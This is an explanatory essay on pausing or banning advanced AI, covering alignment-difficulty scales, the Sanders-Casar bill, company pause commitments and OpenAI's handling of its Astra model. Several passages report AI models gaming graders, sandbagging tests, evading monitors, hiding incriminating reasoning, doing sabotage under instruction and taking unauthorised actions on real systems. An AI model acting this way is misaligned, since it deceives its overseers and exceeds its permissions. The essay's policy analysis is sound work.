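Alignment means making a system's aims match those its developers and users intend. Yudkowsky and Belrose agree that a misaligned superintelligence would be terrible, but disagree about how hard alignment is. Sammy Martin's *Ten Levels of AI Alignment Difficulty* (2023), a post on the forum LessWrong, grades that difficulty by the methods that would be enough to achieve alignment. Level 10 is the worst on Martin's scale, which runs in the opposite direction to Crawford's.

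At difficulty 1, systems are safe more or less by default. At 2, developers need careful training with human feedback, and at 3 they also need AI systems to provide some of the feedback. From 4 upwards, good behaviour in training is no longer good evidence of good aims, so developers need tools for inspecting their models' internals and AI help to supervise them. Near the top of the scale they need fundamentally new science, and at 10 alignment is impossible.

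Anthropic described three broader scenarios in *Core Views on AI Safety*, an essay from March 2023. In the optimistic scenario, existing methods are largely sufficient. In the intermediate one, catastrophe is plausible, but enough scientific and engineering work can prevent it. In the pessimistic one, nobody can control a system that is broadly more capable than people, so nobody should build one. The three scales line up roughly as follows, counting only the risk from misalignment:

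| Martin's difficulty | Anthropic's scenario | Crawford level of advanced AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | Optimistic | 2 or safer |
| 4 to 7 | Intermediate | 2 if developers finish the work in time, otherwise 1 |
| 8 to 10 | Pessimistic | 1, unless a scientific breakthrough comes in time |

Martin's scale makes the first two premises more exact. Let *d* be the true difficulty and *m* the greatest difficulty that developers can handle, which rises as research advances. The first premise is that *d* is greater than *m* today. The second is that *d* will still be greater than *m* when somebody builds the system.

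For example, suppose that *d* is 6, that developers can now handle 4, and that they gain one level every three years. They will be ready in six years. If somebody builds the system in four years, it will be at Crawford level 1. A two-year stop would be just long enough to bring it to level 2, if safety research continued at the same pace.

A temporary stop is most useful if *d* is between 3 and 10. If *d* were 3, developers would already be ready, and a stop would gain nothing. A temporary stop would only postpone the catastrophe if *d* were 10, and only a permanent ban would prevent it.

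Nobody knows *d*, and the good behaviour of today's models may be weak evidence of its value. Anthropic warned in 2023 that a pessimistic world might look like an optimistic one until very powerful systems existed. It also said that if the evidence pointed to the pessimistic scenario, its job would be to sound the alarm so that the world could prevent the development of dangerous AI. Anthropic therefore accepts much of the argument for stopping in that scenario, and disagrees with Yudkowsky and Soares mainly about how likely it is.

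In autumn 2026, Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher and a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, spoke of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". Forbes Australia reported the remark in "'Sock puppets': the Hinton Lectures ring a three-year alarm bell" (November 2026). Christiano worries that training rewards models for high scores instead of for helping people, and that models are learning to game the grading. This directly challenges the white box argument, because gradient descent can only improve whatever the score measures.

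According to the Center for AI Safety's "AISN #81" (September 2026), Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the risk of extinction within a decade above 10% but judged current models low-risk. A rating can reflect both judgments if it gives one level for today and another for a later date, since the danger would come from models that don't exist yet.

Neither statement quite means that AI is at Crawford level 1. A takeover could happen because no amount of care would have been enough, or because a company in a hurry didn't take enough care. The estimates are also personal judgements. Still, a 10% risk over a decade is about 1% a year. British safety regulators consider an industrial risk intolerable if it gives a member of the public more than a 1 in 10,000 chance of death each year, and Hubinger's estimate is about 100 times that limit. A risk can therefore be intolerable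 even if advanced AI is probably at level 2.

### Could a stop work?

The third premise is the least controversial. Bensinger and colleagues point out that the leading AI companies openly aim to build AI that can do anything a human can do. Progress might stall, or the companies might hold back voluntarily, but it would be unwise to rely on either.

Most of the practical objections concern the fourth premise, and the most familiar is that other countries would continue developing AI. Belrose thinks a binding treaty is very unlikely, because each country could gain enormous economic and military benefits by refusing to sign or cheating. She considers the ban on chemical weapons a poor precedent because advanced AI would be far more useful than chemical weapons. If only some countries stopped, less careful ones would take the lead.

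PauseAI agrees that a national pause might fail, and calls the situation a classic prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by continuing, whether or not the other stops, though both would be better off if both stopped. It proposes a treaty with penalties for countries that don't comply. It thinks economic sanctions might be enough, but that military intervention might be necessary in extreme cases.

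Whether this is a prisoner's dilemma depends on what governments believe. If they think the winner of the race will rule the world, each has a reason to cheat. If they all think advanced AI is at Crawford level 1, no country would expect to win the race or to gain anything by continuing when the others have stopped. A treaty would then need inspections mainly to reassure everyone.

In September 2026 President Trump told the United Nations that "whoever wins superintelligence wins", according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). As long as governments think like this, Belrose's objection is strong.

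Some company leaders seem more willing to stop. Early in 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said he would support a pause if he knew other countries and companies were pausing too. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, was "absolutely in favor of trying" to slow down if other countries did too. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, quotes these remarks. The remarks commit the two leaders to little while nobody else is pausing, but they suggest that credible checks on competitors could change what companies do.

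Even a treaty might not prevent hidden projects. Belrose expects illegal laboratories to rent computers in countries that haven't stopped, and to care less about safety than legal laboratories do. PauseAI replies that the leading models need special buildings and huge amounts of electricity, which are hard to hide. Governments could also track sales of the specialised chips, because the United States, the Netherlands and Taiwan control most of the supply chain.

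This seems right for the largest projects at first, but secret projects could become easier to hide. If developers learned to train the same model with a third as much computing power each year, a project that once needed 100,000 chips would need about 400 after five years. If a stop slowed progress so that the requirement fell by only a third each year, the project would still need about 13,000. An effective ban would therefore have to slow research on training methods as well as model building. PauseAI supports this but admits that it would be harder to enforce, because software is harder to trace than hardware.

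Yudkowsky and Soares propose a very low limit for the same reason. They would make it illegal to keep more than eight of the best AI chips of 2024 without international monitoring. A limit that low would be safer, but it would require inspectors to watch universities and small businesses as well as data centres. Belrose fears that a world government strong enough to enforce a global pause could become a permanent tyranny. Enforcement could also lead to war. She quotes Yudkowsky as saying that countries should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike.

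Belrose also objects that AI would catch up suddenly when the pause ended. Between 2006 and 2021, the computing power that a given sum could buy doubled about every 2.5 years. At that rate, it would grow 16-fold during a ten-year pause (2^4) and 256-fold during a twenty-year one (2^8). Developers could then use all of it at once, which would cause the kind of jump she considers most dangerous.

PauseAI would also pause the relevant hardware improvements, and would not let development resume until people knew how to build safe AI. It also doubts that a large jump is likely. Chip makers might invest less if they could no longer sell to companies training bigger models, though they would still have customers running existing models. The objection is strong against a pause that ends on a fixed date, but weaker against one that ends only when the safety problem is solved. However, Belrose predicts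 that politicians would end a pause under pressure from foreign competition, whatever the state of safety research.

Belrose also thinks a pause would hold back the safety research it was meant to allow. Before GPT-3, an OpenAI language model from 2020, alignment researchers had nothing like a general AI system to study and worked mostly on theory. She thinks they achieved little. In 2023 she warned that a pause would leave researchers testing ideas on GPT-4, which she thought was already quite well aligned.

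This objection has become weaker since then. If a pause began today, researchers could spend years studying models that recognise tests, evade monitors and cooperate to cheat, though they still might not learn how a much more capable system would behave. PauseAI would allow some larger training runs if developers could give assurances of their safety. This exception is sensible, but it makes PauseAI's proposal partly conditional.

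Finally, a stop could delay medicines and other benefits, or lose them for good if AI became taboo. PauseAI tries to limit the loss by restricting only the largest general models and stating when work could resume. But it states that condition in two ways. One is a broad technical and democratic consensus that people know how to build frontier AI safely, and the other is that provably safe AI becomes possible. Experts might reach a consensus within years, but a proof that a huge neural network is safe in the real world may never come, so a pause that depended on one could easily become permanent.

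PauseAI also acknowledges the risk that politicians will adopt a compromise that is worse than no pause at all, such as a national pause that lets worse developers win or a treaty that nobody enforces. So both sides agree that a badly designed pause could do harm, but Belrose expects a bad design and PauseAI hopes to prevent one.

PauseAI's preference for controls on development comes from its own scale, *4 Levels of AI safety regulation*, which covers use at level 1, release at level 2, training at level 3, and hardware and algorithms at level 4. PauseAI thinks that levels 1 and 2 offer little protection against extinction, because rules about use depend on millions of people behaving well, and rules about release still allow a dangerous model to escape or leak from the laboratory. That conclusion follows if advanced AI is at Crawford level 1 because of misalignment, since the danger then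 begins during development.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

US Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, proposed a partial version of such a stop in a bill they announced on 3 September 2026 and introduced on 23 September. Lawmakers in Britain have a similar aim, according to *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026).

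The American bill combines a permanent ban with a temporary pause. Stan (2026) explains in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* that the ban covers any system that beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or that could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. The pause covers systems trained with at least 10^25 operations, about the same threshold as the EU AI Act's. It would start at once and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Companies would then need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI.

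People who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies could face what Sanders and Casar call the "corporate death penalty" in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. The new department would also supervise the destruction of any existing superintelligence, though if the first premise is true, that would probably come too late.

The bill also bans any system with even one "superintelligence precursor characteristic", meaning a trait that "could lead to" superintelligence. The bill lists six such traits, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), including the ability to automate or greatly accelerate AI research and the ability to get around restrictions and hack into computers. Roll Call also mentions the ability to help design weapons of mass destruction, to deceive humans, and to modify the system's own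 functions.

Several of these traits resemble the capability thresholds in company frameworks, but the bill's consequences are stricter. Under its framework, OpenAI can release a model that can help make biological weapons if the safeguards are good enough. Under the bill, nobody could develop, own, fund or use such a model, whatever its safeguards. The bill therefore places some systems at Crawford level 1 that the companies place at level 2.

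This could outlaw models that people already use. As Reason points out, the sponsors said that today's models can hack into computers and automate research. In November 2026 the testing organisation METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research. Lawyers could argue about whether this means AI is "greatly" accelerating research. Deception seems an even broader trait, since almost any chatbot can write a convincing lie.

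The AI researcher and critic Gary Marcus worries about advanced AI but rejects the bill. In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Marcus (2026) supports a new agency and thinks a temporary pause may be necessary, perhaps for a number of years. But he calls a permanent, unilateral ban too broad and thinks it would guarantee that the United States fell behind. He also considers the bill naive about how hard it is to measure AI against people. A model may be better than specialists at mathematics and still fail at an office task, so whether it beats people in "most" domains depends on how one counts the domains.

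Marcus objects that lifting the bill's ban would take an act of Congress. He prefers wording by Anthony Aguirre that would let developers build more powerful systems once they had shown a capable independent authority, with high assurance, that alignment, control and oversight were sufficient. Aguirre's wording is better suited to a rating that can change. If a system is at level 1 only with today's methods, the rule should include a way to take better methods into account.

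Supporters of the bill include employees of the companies it would restrict. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, quotes a Google DeepMind engineer, Swante Scholz, who thinks an existential catastrophe is the most likely outcome on the current path. Sanders answered the objection about China by pointing to Ronald Reagan's nuclear treaty with Mikhail Gorbachev. The bill would make similar agreements a goal of American policy, but the domestic pause would not depend on them. Reagan's treaty required both countries to destroy missiles, so the comparison supports negotiation more than it supports stopping first.

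The bill had not become law by early December 2026, and Cappelletti thought it was unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress. It will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first. Casar has since called for a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and build better AI, and thinks that some Republicans might support it. The term appears only once in the original bill, without a definition, so even the narrower version would need new drafting.

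### What if the probability of level 1 is uncertain?

Nobody has to be certain that advanced AI is at level 1 to support a stop. Let *q* be the probability that the first two premises are true, *b* the chance that somebody would then build the system if development continued, and *s* the chance that a stop would prevent this for good, for instance by allowing time to solve alignment. If the system would kill all 8 billion people, then:

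expected deaths prevented = *q* × *b* × *s* × 8 billion

With invented values of 10% for *q*, 80% for *b* and 50% for *s*, a stop would prevent 320 million expected deaths. Suppose that advanced AI would otherwise prevent a tenth of the roughly 60 million deaths in the world each year. A ten-year stop would then result in 60 million deaths that AI would have prevented. On these figures the stop is worthwhile, and would be even if *q* were only 2%.

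Now suppose two people agree that *q* is 10%, but one thinks a stop has only a 5% chance of working. By that person's estimate, the expected number of deaths prevented falls to 32 million, too few to outweigh the harm from stopping. The two could argue about alignment without discovering that they disagree about whether a stop would work.

A stop can also make things worse, as Belrose fears. In this example, there is a 90% chance that careful developers could manage the risk. If a national stop gave careless developers the lead, it might raise the chance of extinction in those cases by 5 percentage points, adding 4.5 points to the overall risk (90% × 5). Even with a 50% chance of working, the stop would remove only 4 points (10% × 80% × 50%). The same estimate of *q* can therefore support a global stop and count against a national one.

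People also value the outcomes differently. Somebody who cares a lot about future generations will accept a much longer delay to avoid extinction, while a patient with an incurable disease may care more about the next ten years. Others object to the calculation itself, because they think no company has the right to impose a 10% risk of death on people who haven't agreed to it. On that view, stopping could be right even if continuing had larger expected benefits. But stopping would also leave some people worse off without their agreement.

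People who agree on all of this may still disagree about when to stop, because they may expect different amounts of warning. If dangerous systems will show clear signs before they can take over, it may be better to continue for now and stop when the signs appear. Waiting is reasonable only if somebody will recognise the signs and still be able to stop development. Miotti (2026) argues in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* that governments should act now and not wait for "another warning shot".

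## Should development pause when a system crosses a danger threshold?

A conditional pause halts development only when a system crosses a stated threshold, and only until the required safeguards are in place. It is a plan for people who would rather wait for clear signs of danger than stop now. Anthropic promised such a pause in 2023 and withdrew the promise in February 2026. OpenAI faced the first real test of a similar rule six months later, when it couldn't rule out that its model Astra had crossed the company's highest threshold for hacking.

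### How a conditional pause works

The trigger is a test result that regulators or companies choose in advance. For example, they could divide the task of spreading to new computers without human help into steps, and require a pause when a model can do 80% of the steps with 80% reliability. If the task had ten steps, such a model would still be unable to do two of them and would complete the other eight without a mistake only about 17% of the time (0.8^8). The pause would therefore begin before the model could do the whole task, which leaves a safety margin.

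The margin has to allow for growth between tests and for abilities that the tests miss:

trigger = danger level ÷ (growth between tests × factor by which tests underestimate the model)

Suppose, with invented figures, that a model becomes dangerous when it can do 40 hours of skilled hacking work without help, and that the amount it can do doubles every four months. If developers test every six months, that amount can grow 2.8-fold (2^1.5) between tests. If the tests also bring out only half of what the model can do, developers would have to pause when they measure about 7 hours. With monthly tests, they could wait until they measure about 17.

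But frequent testing can make each test worse. In October 2024, Anthropic raised the maximum interval between its full assessments from three months to six, because the shorter interval had led staff to test often instead of thoroughly.

To resume, the developer has to provide enough evidence that the harm won't occur, for example by showing that the model is less capable than the test suggested or that new safeguards are good enough. It is hard to say beforehand how much evidence is enough. The forum post *Responsible scaling policy TLDR* favours such pauses but says it is too early to know which safeguards work well or how to be sure that a risk has gone. Without an agreed standard, a pause could last indefinitely or end whenever the developer liked.

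### Waiting compared with stopping now

Supporters of a conditional pause think it would give safety researchers more useful time than an immediate stop. Researchers would have more powerful models to study when the pause came. The pause might also last longer, because clearer evidence of danger would make politicians and the public more willing to keep it going. Before the pause, people would also see how criminals misuse AI and how institutions adapt to it.

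A conditional pause should also attract more support. Almost anyone can agree that companies shouldn't build a system that tests show to be very dangerous, and nobody has to give up anything they are already doing. Belrose objects that a pause would help careless developers and end in a sudden jump. These objections are weaker if the pause comes later, has wider support and ends only when the safeguards are ready.

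An unconditional stop is simpler to explain and harder to manipulate. It also avoids the main danger of waiting, that nobody notices a system has crossed the threshold until it is too late. Developers test a model after at least some of its training, so the dangerous system already exists when they get the result. By then, someone could have stolen it, or it could have acted against the developer.

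The usual reply is to set the trigger so low that a model reaches it long before it becomes dangerous. According to *Responsible scaling policy TLDR*, this assumes that people can think of every major kind of risk, find simple tasks that give early warning of each, and get the AI system to genuinely try those tasks.

All three assumptions are plausible for hacking, where developers can watch a model progress from easy targets to hard ones. They are much less safe to make for misalignment. OpenAI found that Astra could deliberately underperform in tests without its monitors detecting it, at least when researchers pushed it to evade them. OpenAI's framework partly addresses this by using a cautious upper estimate of a model's ability if testers can't overcome the underperformance. But if a model hides its ability well, testers may have no basis for an estimate.

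Governments would also need to prepare for a conditional pause before a model reaches the trigger, because a treaty can take years to negotiate. The lower the trigger, the closer a conditional pause comes to an unconditional one. In 2023 the two might have begun years apart, but now that a company has released a model it rates as Critical, a cautious trigger could require a pause almost immediately.

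### Anthropic's promise to pause

In its first policy, Anthropic committed to pause the training of more capable models, or delay their release, whenever it couldn't comply with the safety procedures for their ASL. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund on the blog of the research organisation GovAI, traces how an exception to this commitment grew. In 2023 it covered only an "extreme emergency", such as when a clearly bad actor's recklessness was likely to cause an imminent global catastrophe. Under the second version, Anthropic could lower its safeguards if another developer had passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protections. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall danger and press the American government to act.

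By late 2024, a single dangerous competitor could have released Anthropic from its promise, but many people still understood it as binding. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), quotes Oliver Habryka, a longtime critic of the company, as saying that its employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy would bind them even if they later wanted to back out. Drake Thomas, who works at Anthropic, agreed that many statements from 2023 and 2024 had made the commitments sound much firmer than they turned out to be. He called this poor judgement, including on his own part.

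Anthropic removed the promise on 24 February 2026, mainly because it believed its competitors would continue if it stopped. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, said unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

Anthropic also found that its thresholds gave much less clear results than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing them didn't prove that the risk was high. A long trial that it supported in a real laboratory also gave ambiguous results. By the time such studies finished, more powerful models were available. Anthropic had hoped to persuade governments and other companies to act when a model crossed a threshold, but saying that it couldn't rule out the risk was a weak argument for action.

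It also expected to need some safeguards that no company could put in place alone. RAND's highest security level, SL5, is meant to withstand the most capable state hackers when they make a target their top priority. RAND called it "currently not possible" and thought reaching it would probably take help from national security agencies.

Finally, the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold. The company had been able to afford declaring ASL-3, but a declaration that forced it to pause for a year could have ruined it, and the people judging ambiguous results would have known that. However, this is as good a reason to let someone else judge the results as it is to drop the pause.

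Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but later came to view it more favourably. They thought Anthropic had three options. It could keep the promise and pause, which would mean falling behind. It could keep the promise and use the exception, which would tempt it to argue that its contribution to the danger was small even when it wasn't. Or it could drop the promise and explain why, which they preferred to a commitment that the company wouldn't follow. They also valued the new risk reports, which cover some models that only Anthropic's staff can use.

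Williams and Freund still saw a drawback. A pause by a leading company would have been a credible signal that the danger was serious, and might have pushed others to act. A company that reports an unacceptably high risk and then justifies a release won't get the same reaction. They also feared that other companies would weaken their promises without becoming more open in return. They argued that if competition was the problem, Anthropic should have been campaigning harder for regulation. In June 2026, Anthropic became the first leading developer to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

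Mowshowitz was harsher, though he agreed that it was better to announce the change than to break the promise quietly later. He argued that people had relied on the commitment when deciding whether to work for Anthropic or support it, so the company should lose trust even if the change was right. He thought Anthropic should now describe its plans as intentions rather than commitments. Chris Painter of the testing organisation METR worried about a "frog-boiling" effect, in which danger rises slowly and no single moment sets off an alarm.

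These criticisms and the defence of the change can both be right. The old promise was probably unworkable, and Anthropic gained from people's belief in it. Anyone reading a company's scale today has good reason to check the exceptions first.

### What Anthropic still promises

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy contains three commitments that depend on competitors:

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
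|---|---|
| It has a highly capable model, or soon will, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | To delay development and release as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead |
| There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong argument for safety | To delay as needed until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs |
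| There is strong evidence that a competitor has a significantly better precaution, which Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

"Highly capable" means past the automated-research threshold, so neither promise of delay applies to a model whose only dangerous ability is helping people make weapons. The first promise also lasts only as long as Anthropic's lead. If Anthropic were six months ahead and needed ten months to make its model safe, it could proceed after six months or less with the safety work unfinished.

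The table has no row for a close race in which at least one competitor is careless. Anthropic doesn't promise to delay then, although that case worries the company most and is perhaps the most likely. The standard of evidence also makes a pause harder to trigger. Claude Opus 4 got stricter safeguards because Anthropic couldn't rule out danger, but under the first two commitments, Anthropic has to wait only if it has clear or strong evidence about its competitors. It admits that it will often lack the information to tell.

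Since April 2026, the policy has also said that Anthropic may pause in other circumstances. The current version says the company would "strongly consider" pausing to make its models safer. Anthropic and OpenAI both paused some training in the summer of 2026.

### How OpenAI handled Astra

OpenAI still had a rule to halt further development at the Critical threshold until it had specified adequate safeguards. A model can reach that threshold in cybersecurity by exploiting unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or by planning and carrying out new kinds of attack on them when given only a goal.

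On the evening of 6 August 2026, after several days of tests, OpenAI concluded that it couldn't rule out a Critical rating for Astra. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). The company paused any internal work with Astra that didn't yet meet stricter security requirements, and began monitoring all of the model's work as an agent, including in training and tests. It also told the US government that it planned to delay the release. A White House official quoted in Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) said the company did so voluntarily.

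OpenAI was already dealing with the Hugging Face incident, which it had disclosed on 21 July. Astra wasn't involved, but the incident had exposed weaknesses in OpenAI's training and testing environments. The model involved was running internally without the safeguards OpenAI used for customers at the time. The company later concluded that those safeguards would have prevented the attack.

In its post of 18 August, OpenAI described a broader slowdown. Much of it concerned reinforcement learning, a method of training in which a model learns by trial and error to earn rewards. OpenAI's posts of August and September give these details:

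| What OpenAI paused | When it began | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier models in research that could run code or use tools with internet access | Immediately after the Hugging Face incident | A restricted way of running code returned fairly quickly; other work resumed case by case |
| Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release, including some Astra training | After the incident | Two weeks |
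| Work with Astra that didn't meet the new security requirements | 7 August | Until each project complied; many were still on hold on 18 August |
| The largest planned run of reinforcement learning | On hold by 18 August | Until 28 August |
| Some smaller experimental runs | Not stated | Still on hold on 1 September |

OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest. It now required monitoring for every reinforcement-learning run and test in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor, used tools. For Astra, it required monitoring of all tool use. Besides the 20% extra computing needed for monitoring, OpenAI reported "great cost and delays" to its research from the engineering work, but gave no figure.

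On 1 September OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. The model might have seen some of the answers during training, so OpenAI built a new test from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws. Astra did far better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol, and found and used two previously unknown flaws in the process. In tests led by human experts, it also broke through the defences of a hardened web browser and a hardened operating system. On another test, ExploitGym, Astra scored only 42.4% (Android Central, *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*), so a model can evidently be rated Critical and still fail at many hacking tasks.

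The results for safeguards were mostly good. Astra refused 91.5% of harmful hacking requests that used jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also built a test based on the Hugging Face incident, which gives a model a very hard task and a chance to attack the surrounding systems instead of solving it. With its usual safeguards removed, GPT-5.6 Sol attempted an attack in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did.

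There were also warnings. Astra is better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling what it writes in its reasoning, and less likely to include anything incriminating there. When researchers told it to carry out certain kinds of sabotage, it sometimes evaded OpenAI's internal monitors. Six days after the release, OpenAI added a caution to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that finding no failures in its tests doesn't establish that the model is reliable elsewhere, partly because the model may recognise tests.

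OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, four weeks after it first raised the alarm. Ordinary users could ask for help with defensive tasks such as checking code for flaws, but not with creating attacks. A small group of testers got the advanced features first, and OpenAI planned to extend them to defenders through the Daybreak Blue programme. OpenAI also monitors Astra for misaligned behaviour whenever customers have it use tools, which again takes significant computing power.

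### What made the companies pause

Fortune (2026) reported that this was the first time OpenAI had paused parts of its development for safety reasons, and noted that the company's framework had committed it to pausing at the Critical threshold. OpenAI's account suggests that the threshold caused only part of the slowdown, so the pause does not by itself show that the scale worked as designed.

The two-week pause in training followed the Hugging Face incident. By 29 July, more than a week before OpenAI raised the possibility of a Critical rating, its chief executive, Sam Altman, had said that the breach had forced the company to pause training. OpenAI told reporters in August that its new safeguards were not a direct reaction to the incident. In its post, the company gave both the incident and Astra's abilities as reasons for slowing down.

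Anthropic is a useful comparison because it paused some of its work when it was no longer committed to doing so and no capability threshold required it. In late July and early August, Anthropic and the AI Security Institute reported incidents in which Claude models had taken unauthorised actions on real computer systems during tests. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company then stopped outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models, briefly stopped its own, and paused the riskier parts of reinforcement learning for several weeks. Some of those parts were still on hold at the end of August. Earlier in the year, it had frozen changes to its training environments for about a month and found problems in more than 10% of the environments.

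A company with a rule about pausing and a company without one each halted part of its training for a few weeks after its models had attacked real systems. The incidents seem to have prompted the pauses more than any threshold did. An incident is a worse trigger than a threshold because it comes after some of the harm. An OpenAI researcher quoted in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) hoped the companies would act proactively next time.

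Because Astra might be rated Critical, OpenAI imposed its strictest security requirements on the model and delayed its release, although Astra had hurt nobody. Projects stopped until they met the requirements. Without a written threshold, the company might have treated a high score on a hacking test only as a selling point.

But OpenAI never halted all work on Astra, even though the phrase "halt further development" seems to require it. OpenAI could argue that the rule didn't yet apply in August, because it had only failed to rule out a Critical rating. When it confirmed the rating on 1 September, it announced in the same post that its safeguards were sufficient for release, so there was no day on which it officially had a Critical model without adequate safeguards. This could be interpreted generously, as the company taking precautions 25 days before it was sure, or more sceptically, as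 evidence that a company can avoid the full pause if it controls the date of the rating.

OpenAI announced its doubts before anyone forced it to, which also counts against Anthropic's worry that thresholds with burdensome consequences discourage honest ratings. But OpenAI could expect a fairly short delay. It knew roughly what to build, such as better isolation and wider monitoring, and finished enough of it within weeks. Neither company has yet had to choose between keeping its schedule and waiting for a safeguard that might take two years to invent. Voluntary scales can apparently produce short, partial pauses when the company knows how to end them, but there is little reason to expect them to produce a long one.

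Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded a nonprofit that works on AI standards, made a similar criticism. He called the slowdowns a good first step but told Nolan that the world needs "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier, not just ad hoc decisions".

### Competitors as a reason to continue

A company whose system crosses a threshold can argue that it should continue because the system adds little to the existing danger. Both Anthropic and OpenAI allow this argument under certain conditions. Anthropic's policy defines it as a comparison with the risks "unavoidably posed by other AI systems", and requires the company to explain what it knows about its competitors' safeguards and what it has done to raise public awareness of the danger.

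The argument works best for misuse. If a criminal can already get the same help from another company's model, withholding a second model achieves little. The argument is much weaker for misalignment, because each misaligned system can cause a catastrophe by itself. Suppose five companies each run a system with an independent 2% chance of causing one. The total risk is 1 − 0.98^5, or about 9.6%. If one company stops, the total falls to about 7.8%, a reduction of 1.8 percentage points, which is almost all of that company's 2% risk.

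Anthropic also claims that a careful company can reduce the total risk by staying in the race, because it can do safety research on the best models and influence its competitors. In the same example, the company's presence would have to reduce each of the other four companies' risks from 2% to about 1.5% to offset the risk from its own system. That could happen if it invented a safeguard that everyone copied. But its presence might also make the others hurry, and if their risks rose even slightly, staying would add more to the total risk than the 2% from its own system.

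Each company can use the same reasoning about the others, which makes the word "unavoidably" doubtful. If five companies each continue because the other four will, they could avoid all of the risk by stopping together. Mowshowitz expects the argument to become an almost universal excuse. Anthropic has tried to limit that by promising to say so when it thinks its models pose a significant absolute risk, even if their marginal risk is small. This doesn't reduce the risk, but it helps the public judge the company's decision.

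A competitor's unsafe model doesn't make a company's own model any safer, so it gives the company no reason to reduce its monitoring for misaligned behaviour, even where it justifies relaxing filters against misuse.

### Who should decide that a system has crossed a threshold?

If companies would fall too far behind by pausing alone, and have reasons not to admit that they should pause, they could let others decide. The GovAI paper *Coordinated Pausing* describes how developers could do this together. Each developer tests its models for dangerous abilities. When a model fails a set of tests, its developer pauses certain research and development, the other developers do the same, and they investigate the problem during the pause. Because its competitors pause too, a company doesn't fall behind them by being honest about its results.

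The paper calls the scheme promising but warns that it might violate antitrust law, since competitors who agree to hold back their products can look like a cartel. The scheme would also put a lot of pressure on whoever ran the tests, because one failed test could stop the whole industry.

A government could avoid the antitrust problem by making the rule itself. In July 2026, 1,224 employees of leading AI companies asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (Mowshowitz) reproduces the text and stresses that the signatories asked for the means to slow down later, not for a slowdown now. While people were still signing, one count found that about 10% of Anthropic's staff and 3% of OpenAI's had signed. Both companies endorsed the letter. Fortune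 (2026) reported that the companies wanted neutral, government-backed rules that could bind everyone at the same time and make a slowdown verifiable.

Anthropic wants third parties eventually to judge safety arguments and decide which developers must make them. Countries would try to agree on standards of evidence so that developers couldn't look for the most lenient standard. Anthropic suggests that, until then, auditors and standards bodies could do some of this work under voluntary arrangements.

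A conditional pause should begin during development, so outsiders would need access to models then. The summer's incidents showed that companies can provide access. Anthropic signed an agreement with METR for an eight-week independent investigation, which gives METR wide access to records and allows employees to share confidential information. But METR is reviewing incidents that have already happened, under a contract the company chose to sign. Voluntary access can also end, as it did for the AI Security Institute with Mythos 5.1. The month before, the institute had caught agents from OpenAI and Anthropic taking unauthorised actions, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*.

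Outside assessment can also be slow. A thorough one can take more than 20 working days, about as long as OpenAI took from its first doubts about Astra to the release. Unless the outside body started work during training, every pause would last at least a month longer than the company thought necessary. Such a delay may be worth accepting for a Critical model, but it would be hard to justify for every small update.

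Outside bodies can also make mistakes, and they have incentives of their own. Officials may be too cautious if people will blame them for a disaster but not for delaying a medicine, or too lenient if their government wants to win a race. When the American government forced Anthropic to withdraw Fable and Mythos in June, it had no published threshold, no standard of proof and no clear way for Anthropic to appeal.

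Letting companies decide when to start a pause and outsiders decide when it may end would be a compromise, but it would give companies even more reason to keep quiet, because raising the alarm would mean losing control of their schedules. OpenAI might not have announced its doubts on 7 August if a regulator could then have held Astra back until the following spring. Outsiders who decide when a pause ends therefore also need the power to start one.
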